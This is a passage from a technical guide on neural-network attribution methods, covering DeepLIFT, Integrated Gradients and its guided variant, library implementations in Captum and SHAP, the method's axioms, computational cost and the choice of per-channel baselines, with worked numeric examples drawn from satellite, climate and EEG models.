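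An experiment with one network can't measure this variation. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, a review of plant genomics, warns that attributions can differ between training runs and architectures even when the models predict about equally well, and that credit can shift between correlated motifs. A researcher who wants to make a claim about biology, rather than about one trained model, should therefore compare attributions from several training runs.

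### Which output to explain

Shrikumar and colleagues give a further reason to explain the class score rather than the probability. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, a sigmoid converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, and the baseline is zero. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, so channel 1 receives a credit of 0.5. With both channels at 100, the probability is still about 1 and the channels share the credit equally, so channel 1 receives only 0.25 even though its contribution to the score has doubled.

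The example in Captum's *DeepLift* documentation applies DeepLIFT to a classifier that returns probabilities. Anyone who copies it should first remove the softmax from the end of the model.

Explaining the score also has a drawback, because a channel can raise every class's score without changing any of the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a channel's average contribution over all classes. If near-infrared contributes 4 to wheat, 4 to barley and 1 to water, the average is 3, and the corrected contributions are 1, 1 and −2. A simpler way to find out why the model chose wheat over barley is to subtract barley's contributions from wheat's. The result for near-infrared is 0, so it didn't help separate the two crops.

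Some models return a grid of predictions, which the user must reduce to a single number before applying DeepLIFT. The binding model in *Multiscale footprints* predicts a value for each position at several scales. The paper sums these values over either a chosen region or the whole sequence, so the DeepLIFT scores show how much each input contributed to the predictions in that region or to the total across the sequence.

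### What Captum and SHAP implement

A paper that reports using DeepLIFT has probably used only part of the published method. Captum implements Rescale but not RevealCancel, which is planned for a later release according to Captum's documentation. SHAP, a library based on Shapley values, includes a version of DeepLIFT called DeepExplainer that averages over many baselines. According to a comment in *deep_tf.py*, an older copy of SHAP's TensorFlow code on GitHub, it doesn't use RevealCancel for ReLUs either. So a user of these libraries should expect (0, 2) for the min network above, even though the DeepLIFT paper recommends a rule that gives (1, 1).

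The original DeepLIFT package offers both rules, and its default for genomics is the combination that did best on the simulated DNA. But its developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.7 and Keras 2.0, which are years out of date, so using it on a current model may require rebuilding the model in an old format.

Captum's source code from June 2026 also has rules for operations that combine two changing inputs, including multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. These rules average each input's effect over both orders in which the inputs can change, which gives the exact Shapley values for that one operation. As a result, Captum gives (0, 2) for a model that calculates the minimum with a subtraction and a ReLU, but (1, 1) for one that calls PyTorch's minimum function, even though the two models always produce the same score. Unlike Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT can give different attributions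 depending on how a network performs a calculation.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the score, so checking the sum is a quick test for unsupported operations. Captum can return any gap between the sum and the change. SHAP checks the sum by default, and the older TensorFlow code stops with an error if the gap reaches 0.01. A large gap means something has gone wrong, but a gap of zero doesn't prove that the attributions are divided correctly among the channels, since (0, 2) and (1, 1) both sum to 2.

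### Reused layers and products

Captum stores the input and output of each activation layer on the layer itself. If a network uses the same ReLU object twice, the values from the second use overwrite those from the first, and Captum stops with an error during the backward pass. Defining a separate ReLU for each use avoids this. A ReLU has no weights, so the change doesn't affect the model's output or require retraining. Reusing a convolution doesn't cause the error, because Captum stores these values only for nonlinear layers.

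Captum can't access the activation functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, such as LSTMs, so the user has to rebuild the layer from separate parts to use DeepLIFT. This matters for EEG and other sensor recordings, where recurrent networks are common.

Multiplication causes errors when a library handles it with ordinary gradients. For x₁x₂ with values of 5 and 2 and a zero baseline, the gradients are 2 and 5. Multiplying each by its channel's value gives 10 and 10, which adds up to twice the score. Captum's rule for products gives 5 and 5. PyHealth, a library for healthcare models, applies DeepLIFT's rules only to activation functions that act on one value at a time. It uses ordinary gradients for everything else, which is exact for linear layers but not for products.

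### Attention and transformers

Transformers contain many products of this kind. An attention layer calculates weights from the input and uses them to average value vectors, which also come from the input. Early work had to adapt DeepLIFT by hand. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied the method to the language model BERT with a custom backward pass, because PyTorch's tools couldn't handle the model's attention layers.

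Captum now has a rule for matrix products that divides the credit between the two factors. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so the product rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The rule credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.5 = 1. Together these equal 2.2, the full change in the product. A band can therefore receive credit for directing the model's attention, even if the model then takes its information from another band.

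The rule applies only if the model's code performs these multiplications as separate steps. Captum has no rule for layer normalization, which rescales each token using its own mean and variance, or for PyTorch's fused attention function, which does the whole calculation in one call. It uses ordinary gradients for both without warning, so checking the sum is especially important for transformers.

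Most of the methods proposed for transformers since then build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a relative of DeepLIFT that passes the class score itself backward instead of a difference from a baseline. *Playing the network backward* describes two approaches:

- Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) treat the attention weights and the normalization statistics as constants, and pass credit only through the value vectors.
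- AttnLRP (2024) also passes credit back through the calculation of the attention weights.

This choice can change the ranking of the channels. If near-infrared determines where the model attends and red supplies the information at those locations, the first approach gives near-infrared no credit for directing attention, while AttnLRP can give it some. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP needs no special backward pass. A programmer can modify the products, normalization and activation functions, leave the linear layers unchanged, and then calculate Gradient * Input.

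*MambaLIFT* (2026) stays closer to DeepLIFT. It explains VMamba, an image model, by comparing the input with a baseline, and it adapts an LRP rule for convolutions so that the total credit stays the same across each convolution. Each new kind of layer has needed new rules, whereas Integrated Gradients uses ordinary gradients for every layer.

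## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients computes ordinary gradients at many inputs between the baseline and the actual input. Like DeepLIFT, it gives every channel at every position an attribution, and the attributions add up to the change in the class score from the baseline to the actual input. It has more mathematical guarantees than the other three methods, though some early claims about those guarantees were too strong.

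### The line from baseline to input

Integrated Gradients gradually turns the baseline x′ into the input x. The inputs on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. With a zero baseline, every value at α = 0.5 is half its final value. Sundararajan and colleagues multiply the change in each value by its average gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{c,ij} = (x_{c,ij}-x'_{c,ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,ij}}\Big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

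For the earlier product x₁x₂, with channel values of 5 and 2 and a zero baseline, the gradients at α are 2α for channel 1 and 5α for channel 2. Their averages along the line are 1 and 2.5. Multiplying these by the channel values gives each channel 5, and the two add up to the score of 10. Multiplying by only the gradients at the end of the line gave each channel 10.

The average includes the part of the line where the score was still rising, so a band whose effect has leveled off still receives credit.

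### How many steps to use

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{c,ij} \approx (x_{c,ij}-x'_{c,ij})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{c,ij}}\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

For the product above, the result approaches the true value as m grows:

| steps | attribution of each channel | sum | gap from the true change of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
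| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11 | 10% |
| 20 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 5.05 | 10.1 | 1% |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in the class score, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the two values and adding steps if they differ. The number of steps needed depends on the network and can vary between inputs, so it's worth making this comparison for every input.

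As with DeepLIFT, a small gap doesn't prove that each channel's attribution is accurate. With Integrated Gradients, the errors from using too few steps can cancel when the attributions are summed. If the score is x₁² − x₂² and both channels are 1, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which also add up to 0. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the channel totals change would catch this error.

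### Channel totals

Because of completeness, the channel totals, T_c, account for the whole change in the score:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} T_c = y(x)-y(x')$$

Consider a model with two input channels that reads only channel 1. It multiplies that channel's values at two pixels, which are 3 and 2, so the score is 6. Channel 2 has values of 4 and 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions are:

| | pixel 1 | pixel 2 | channel total |
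|---|---|---|---|
| channel 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We could have found the totals without calculating the map. The gradient for channel 2 is zero everywhere, so its total must be 0 and, by completeness, channel 1's total must be 6. The same argument applies to any model that uses only one channel, however complicated the model is.

The split between pixels is less certain. If we raised pixel 1 to its final value before changing pixel 2, pixel 1 would receive 0 and pixel 2 would receive 6, but the total for channel 1 would still be 6.

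Sundararajan and colleagues similarly used totals for a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score, while all other pairs contributed −3%. Their image figures, by contrast, combine the color channels before display. One figure of a retina shows positive attributions in green and negative ones in red, which a reader could easily mistake for the image's green and red channels.

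### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms, which are properties that should hold for every network, input and baseline. Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b) are their names for the first two axioms below.

| axiom | exact statement | what it means for channels |
|---|---|---|
| sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one value and have different scores, that value gets a nonzero attribution. | A value that changed the score by itself can't get zero. |
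| dummy | If the score never depends on a value, that value gets 0. | An unused channel gets 0 at every position. |
| implementation invariance | Two networks with the same score for every input get the same attributions. | Rewriting the layers doesn't change the channel totals. |
| completeness | The attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. | The channel totals account for the whole change. |
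| linearity | The attributions for ay₁ + by₂ are a times those for y₁ plus b times those for y₂. | The map for the average of several models is the average of their maps. |
| symmetry | If swapping two values never changes the score, and they are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | A model that treats two sensors interchangeably gives them equal credit for equal readings. |

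Sensitivity applies to a single value, such as one band at one pixel, but Integrated Gradients also gives a guarantee for whole bands. If the input and baseline differ only in the near-infrared band, the near-infrared attributions sum to the entire change in the score. Values in the other bands get zero attribution because their change, x − x′, is zero.

The dummy axiom gives 0 to any channel the model ignores, but a channel the model uses can also get 0. This happens when its value equals the baseline, or when another channel limits the score all along the line, as in the min example. The symmetry axiom applies to symmetry in the model, not in the data. If two sensors always give the same reading but the model has learned to use only one, swapping them changes the score for some possible inputs, so the axiom doesn't require equal credit.

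Integrated Gradients also satisfies affine scale invariance, which means that changing a channel's units doesn't change its attributions, as long as the baseline is converted too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A baseline of 0°F becomes about −17.8°C, so leaving it at zero after the conversion would measure attributions relative to a different temperature.

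The original proof of completeness assumes that the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough, using Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions whose rate of change has an upper limit, which includes ordinary ReLU networks, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

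### Two networks with the same output

Implementation invariance separates Integrated Gradients from DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the following two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If x₁ is at least 1, both inner expressions equal x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂). If x₁ is below 1, neither inner expression is positive, so both networks return 0. The networks therefore give the same score for every input.

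With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, both networks' scores rise from 0 to 1. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the channels are 3α and α, and the score is ReLU(2α − 1). The score stays at 0 until α = 0.5, after which the gradients are 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so their averages over the whole line are 0.5 and −0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for channel 1 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for channel 2 in both networks.

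DeepLIFT's Rescale rule calculates a separate ratio for each ReLU:

1. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5. The inner ReLUs have ratios of 1. The channels get 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
2. In g, the ReLU on channel 1 has an input that rises from −1 to 2 and an output that rises from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. The outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1 in both input and output, so its ratio is 1. The channels get 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

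| | f: channel 1 | f: channel 2 | g: channel 1 | g: channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale as Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time, which explains the difference. In g, the outer ReLU receives 0 and 0 at the baseline, and 2 and 1 at the input. Rescale follows a straight line between those pairs, along which the first value is always larger after the baseline, so the outer ReLU appears active throughout. Integrated Gradients instead changes the original channels steadily, so the first value stays at 0 until α = 1/3 and doesn't overtake the second until α = 0.5, a delay that DeepLIFT ignores.

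Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT with Rescale was usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, especially for simple models. The approximation failed on recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

### Whether this matters for one fixed network

The disagreement may seem irrelevant to someone with a single trained network, who never has to choose between f and g. DeepLIFT's attribution of −1 to channel 2 in g is also reasonable, because setting that channel to zero would raise the score from 1 to 2. If we want to know how a network computes its output, and not only what it outputs, we might want different attributions for f and g.

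But the same problem can occur inside one network. Suppose a model has a third channel and its class score is x₃ + g − f. Because g and f always cancel, the score depends only on channel 3. DeepLIFT nevertheless gives channel 1 a value of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and channel 2 a value of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Integrated Gradients gives both channels 0. An engineer using DeepLIFT could conclude that the model relies slightly on two channels that have no effect on its score.

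Training is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation like this, though parts of a large network may nearly cancel. Problems arise more often when comparing models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function. Converting a model to another software library can also change its layers without changing its output. DeepLIFT's channel totals might therefore change after a conversion even if the model behaves the same.

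Implementation invariance doesn't make the attributions stable between training runs, since two runs almost never produce exactly the same function. It also doesn't make them stable between similar inputs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that if a model uses ReLUs or maximum operations, there may be no limit on how fast an attribution changes with the input. In the min example, a little sensor noise can move all the credit to the other channel, as with Rescale.

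Software can also break the axiom when two channels have equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) when both channels are 1 and the baseline is zero, because the path from the baseline to the input follows x₁ = x₂, where the function has no gradient. A program still returns an answer because it treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. It gives (0, 1) if the network computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and (1, 0) if it uses x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Exact ties are rare in measured data, but they can occur when someone copies one grayscale image into several input channels.

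### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Integrated Gradients is one of many path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. For the two networks above, different routes give different answers:

| route | channel 1 | channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| raise channel 1 first, then channel 2 | 2 | −1 |
| raise channel 2 first, then channel 1 | 1 | 0 |

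Every row adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose a route. The average of the last two rows is the Shapley value, which matches the straight-line result here but not in general.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in the arguments for both claims.

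The first claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a shared project, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But raising a band's value can lower a class score, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't carry over, as Lundstrom and colleagues show. The theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each value moves in one direction, but paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

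For example, suppose the score is x₁ + x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0). A path could raise channel 2 to 1, then raise channel 1 to 1, and finally lower channel 2 back to 0. Channel 1 would get an attribution of 2 and channel 2 would get −1, although channel 2 has the same value in the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients gives channel 1 an attribution of 1 and channel 2 an attribution of 0.

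If the score is x₁ − x₁x₂, the same detour gives all the credit to channel 2 and none to channel 1, even though only channel 1 differs from the baseline. The attributions still sum to the change in score, so completeness alone doesn't guarantee sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues clarify that it does for monotone paths, but not for attribution methods in general. Sundararajan and colleagues and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* state the guarantee without that restriction.

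Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any value from the baseline toward the input never lowers the score. For smooth networks, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average attributions over monotone paths. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both such methods, so the repaired result gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

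The second claim fails because symmetry restricts so few cases. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight whenever two values are equal in both the baseline and the input, and curved otherwise. This path satisfies the symmetry axiom as Sundararajan and colleagues worded it. At a leafy pixel with near-infrared at 0.5 and red at 0.1, the two values differ, so the axiom doesn't constrain the path. But Lerma and Lucas consider their curve artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path could be justified.

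Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved four new characterizations, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients:

- Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. We can rescale every channel so that its baseline is 0 and its input is 1, and symmetry then forces all the channels to move together.
- Proportionality can replace symmetry, if the method also satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. It requires that when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, credit against a zero baseline is proportional to each value.
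- Another version uses symmetric monotonicity with completeness, dummy and linearity. Roughly, if a score is always at least as sensitive to one value as to another, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change.
- The last version starts from products of powers. For x₁²x₂ with a zero baseline, it requires two-thirds of the credit to go to channel 1. A continuity condition extends the rule to other smooth functions.

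*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that each characterization "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". This is right about the class, since all four results consider only methods that depend on the input, a baseline and the function, which excludes DeepLIFT before any other axiom applies. The objection is less fair about the path. The first result derives the straight line from a wider set of paths, and the next two don't assume a path. But the last result requires other methods to treat products exactly as Integrated Gradients does.

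The choice of axioms also matters when channels measure different things. Proportionality makes sense if the inputs are amounts of money, which can be added, but adding a temperature to a voltage has no obvious meaning. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), proportionality requires the split of 0.75 and 0.25 and rules out the equal Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one method is best for every purpose.

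Newer path methods give up some of these properties deliberately. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a user-supplied graph to account for how features depend on one another. It proves versions of five of the six axioms, some with extra conditions, and by elimination the missing one is dummy. A channel that the model ignores could therefore receive credit for influencing one that it uses. This may help with questions about causes in the world, but it is a drawback for someone asking which channels a model uses.

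### Noise and Guided Integrated Gradients

On photographs, Integrated Gradients often scatters attributions over pixels that seem unrelated to the predicted class. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the straight line from the baseline to the input. For one photograph, the prediction hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, but the gradients stayed large. Positive and negative attributions kept accumulating there and largely canceled in the sum. A completeness check can't detect this noise, because the sum is still correct.

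Kapishnikov and colleagues choose the path according to the model:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every value.
2. Among the values that haven't reached the input yet, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those values toward the input, and add each one's movement times its gradient to its attribution.
4. Repeat until every value matches the input.

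The path can move far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version with anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. Adding more anchors brings the result closer to that of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

They tested the methods by comparing attributions with human annotations of where the relevant objects were. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SmoothGrad also reduces noise in the attributions, by averaging them over several copies of the input with random noise added.

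| method | ImageNet photographs | retina photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 |

Guided Integrated Gradients did better than the original method on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did even better. On the retina photographs, Guided Integrated Gradients needed anchors to avoid doing much worse. The test measures only how well a method agrees with people about location, so it provides no evidence about which channels a model relies on.

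In another test, Kapishnikov and colleagues computed attributions along paths that started at an image, passed through random points and returned to the same image. They argue that the correct attributions are zero because the input is the same at the start and end. On one ImageNet classifier, Guided Integrated Gradients had about a quarter of the original method's squared error.

The adaptive path can be misleading for channels that work together. Suppose the score is N + NR, with near-infrared N and red R both equal to 1 and a zero baseline. At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for near-infrared and 0 for red, so red moves first, while it has no effect. Near-infrared then gets all the credit:

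| method | near-infrared | red |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 2 | 0 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, one anchor at the midpoint | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Removing red would halve the score from 2 to 1, so 0 is a poor description of the model's reliance on it.

Guided Integrated Gradients also depends on the channels' units, because it compares gradients between channels. If the score is N + R + NR, where N is near-infrared and R is red, and both bands are 1, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives each band 1.5. Recording near-infrared as a percentage makes its values a hundred times larger and its gradients a hundred times smaller, so the guided method changes near-infrared first and gives it 1 and red 2. Recording red as a percentage instead reverses the result. Standardizing the channels gives them fixed units, but the choice of standardization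 can still affect the ranking.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that this method loses symmetry, but Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Interchangeable inputs with equal values have equal gradients, so the exact method moves them together. The survey also describes the selection rule backward, as following the steepest gradients rather than the shallowest. The method more likely loses linearity, because two models can lead to different paths, and their attributions then needn't add up to those of the combined model.

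### The cost of each method

The table compares the work needed for one 13-band EuroSAT patch and one baseline.

| method | forward passes | backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the chosen layer |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 2, one of them as far as the chosen layer |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| blanking each whole band | 14 | 0 |
| blanking each band in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid | 833 | 0 |
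| exact Shapley values for whole bands | 8,192 | 0 |

Checking completeness for Integrated Gradients takes an extra forward pass on the baseline, which the table leaves out. Using several baselines multiplies the computation for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. With 20 baselines and 50 steps for each, Integrated Gradients needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per patch.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that estimating Shapley values for individual pixels requires one network call per feature, even for a single random ordering of the features. A EuroSAT patch would need 53,248 calls. They also worry that mixtures of the input and baseline may look unlike anything in the training data. The faded inputs along the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients can have the same problem.

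Integrated Gradients can process its steps in parallel because all the points on the line are fixed in advance. A graphics processor with enough memory can run the 50 copies of a patch as one batch, which may take much less than 50 times as long as a single pass. In Guided Integrated Gradients, each step depends on the result of the one before, so only different inputs can be processed in parallel.

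Integrated Gradients takes negligible extra computation for a few disputed predictions. But for 100,000 patches, it needs 5 million forward and 5 million backward passes at 50 steps, while DeepLIFT needs about 200,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes. An engineer could run DeepLIFT on the full set and Integrated Gradients on a random sample of a few hundred patches, using the same baseline. If the two methods' channel totals agree closely on the sample, DeepLIFT is probably adequate for ranking the channels.

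## Choosing a baseline for each channel

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both multiply a channel's difference from the baseline by a measure of how strongly the score responds to that channel. The choice of baseline can therefore change which channel ranks first, and a channel that equals its baseline gets an attribution of 0 no matter how much the model relies on it.

Suppose a model's score is 0.5·T + 3·M, where T is temperature in kelvins and M is soil moisture. The input has T = 290 and M = 0.5. Because the model is linear, both methods give each channel its weight times its difference from the baseline:

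| baseline | T | M | attribution of temperature | attribution of moisture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 145 | 1.5 |
| channel means | 288 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| a hot, dry day | 300 | 0.1 | −5 | 1.2 |
| a cold day with the same moisture | 280 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

Temperature looks almost a hundred times as important as moisture in the first row, but moisture ranks higher in the second. All four rows are correct, because each explains a different change in the score. The first compares the day with one at absolute zero, which is rarely a useful comparison.

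*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a linear model to show that attributions depend on the baseline even without the complexity of a neural network. The obvious attribution, each weight multiplied by its input value, assumes a baseline of zero. Gradient * Input also assumes a zero baseline, and the user can't change it.

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the software prepared the data. In degrees Celsius, it would give temperature an attribution of 8.4 instead of 145. If the software standardizes each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, zero is the channel mean, and the attributions are 1.0 and 1.2. If it rescales each channel to run from 0 to 1, zero is usually the lowest value in the training data. Readers therefore can't interpret "a zero baseline" unless the paper also reports each channel's units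 and scaling.

One channel's baseline can also affect another channel's attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of the function x₁x₂ with both channels equal to 1. With a baseline of zero for both channels, Integrated Gradients gives each channel 0.5. If channel 1's baseline rises to 1, channel 1 gets 0 and channel 2 gets 1, even though channel 2's value and baseline haven't changed. So the channels' baseline values need to make sense together as one input.

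### Start from the comparison

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the answer matters. They trained a network on simulated climate data to estimate the global average temperature, without natural year-to-year variation, from a map of one year's surface temperatures. For one map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained it relative to four baselines:

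| baseline | estimate at the baseline | change to explain | where the largest attributions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | land and midlatitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | the North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and midlatitude oceans |

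Maps computed with the zero baseline show why the planet isn't at 0°C, while those computed with the 1850–1880 baseline show which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. For each baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT defined below, gave almost identical maps. In this small and nearly linear network, the choice of baseline therefore affected the maps far more than the choice of method. The input had only one variable, so the experiment compares locations rather than channels, but the same arithmetic applies to channels.

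A large difference from the baseline doesn't guarantee a large attribution. The 2025 map contained a strong natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific that the 2022 map lacked, but neither method highlighted it. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore this kind of variation.

They argue that classification needs less choice of baseline because the other classes already provide the alternatives, so a single baseline with no information about any class should be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly recommend a baseline with a score near zero. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for 14 networks that work on molecules, justifies its zero baseline by noting that none of the networks detects a pattern in it.

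But two baselines with the same neutral score can rank the channels differently. If the class score is N − R, and the input has near-infrared N = 5 and red R = 2, the baselines (0, 0) and (5, 5) both score 0. The first gives near-infrared an attribution of 5 and red −2, while the second gives them 0 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues add a second condition, that the baseline should contain no signal. Otherwise, the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, slightly altered until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions would partly reflect those alterations. For a satellite image with 13 bands, it is less obvious what an input with no signal would look like.

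### Zero and the channel mean

A zero baseline works well when zero is the normal background. Shrikumar and colleagues use it for handwritten digits, where most of each image is black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls zero "almost always wrong for image inputs", which is too strong for digits but a reasonable warning for photographs.

The main problem is that a model can use low values as evidence. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline doesn't highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Any other constant-color baseline similarly misses the parts of an image that match its color.

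A zero baseline can hide the most important channel. Water reflects very little near-infrared light, so a model might score water as 1 − 2N, where N is near-infrared reflectance. For a pixel with N = 0.02, a zero baseline gives near-infrared an attribution of −0.04, as though it counted slightly against water. A mean baseline of 0.3 gives it +0.56. The low reading is strong evidence for water, but the zero baseline hides this because N = 0 already gives the highest water score.

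A mean baseline measures what is unusual about the input. It can also miss a channel the model relies on, because a channel at its mean gets 0. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-equation model of simplified convection. All three variables had little importance near the center of the system's trajectories, probably because the inputs there were close to the baseline.

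The paper also warns that a mean state may never occur in the data, especially when the input has many variables. If half the patches in a data set are water and half are forest, the mean patch is neither. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on explaining models that detect tumors in tissue slides, argues that the mean also often favors the dominant class. In a data set made up mostly of forest, the mean spectrum looks like forest, so a forest patch would have small attributions even if the model classified it with confidence.

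### Blurred and noisy inputs

Blurring the input keeps its broad pattern and removes fine detail, so the attributions show which details affected the score. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this favors pixels that differ from their neighbors. With several channels, it also favors sharp channels over smooth ones. If red varies from pixel to pixel and another band has the same value everywhere, blurring changes only red, so the other band gets an attribution of 0 at every pixel. Sentinel-2's 60-meter bands are already smooth on the 10-meter grid, so a blurred baseline would lower their attributions regardless of what the model had learned.

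Random noise avoids favoring any particular value, but a single noisy baseline will be close to the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging the attributions over many noisy baselines reduces this problem. You still have to choose a sensible center for the noise. Sturmfels and colleagues also try Gaussian noise centered on the input. In a linear model, the differences between the input and these baselines average to zero, so every channel's attribution approaches 0 as the number of samples grows, unless clipping to the valid range shifts the average.

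*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines to rank electrodes in a depression-detection model. The first is zero, which represents a complete absence of signal. The second, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, disrupts patterns over time. If the noise is independent for each electrode, it also removes the correlations between electrodes, so the attributions include the effect of restoring those correlations.

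Another option is the valid image farthest from the input. If values run from 0 to 1, every channel differs from its baseline by at least 0.5, so no channel gets an attribution of 0 just because it equals the baseline. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this image contains a lot of information about the original. It also makes the attributions unstable. In a model that returns its input, raising a value from 0.49 to 0.51 switches its baseline from 1 to 0 and its attribution from −0.51 to +0.51.

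### Real inputs from another class

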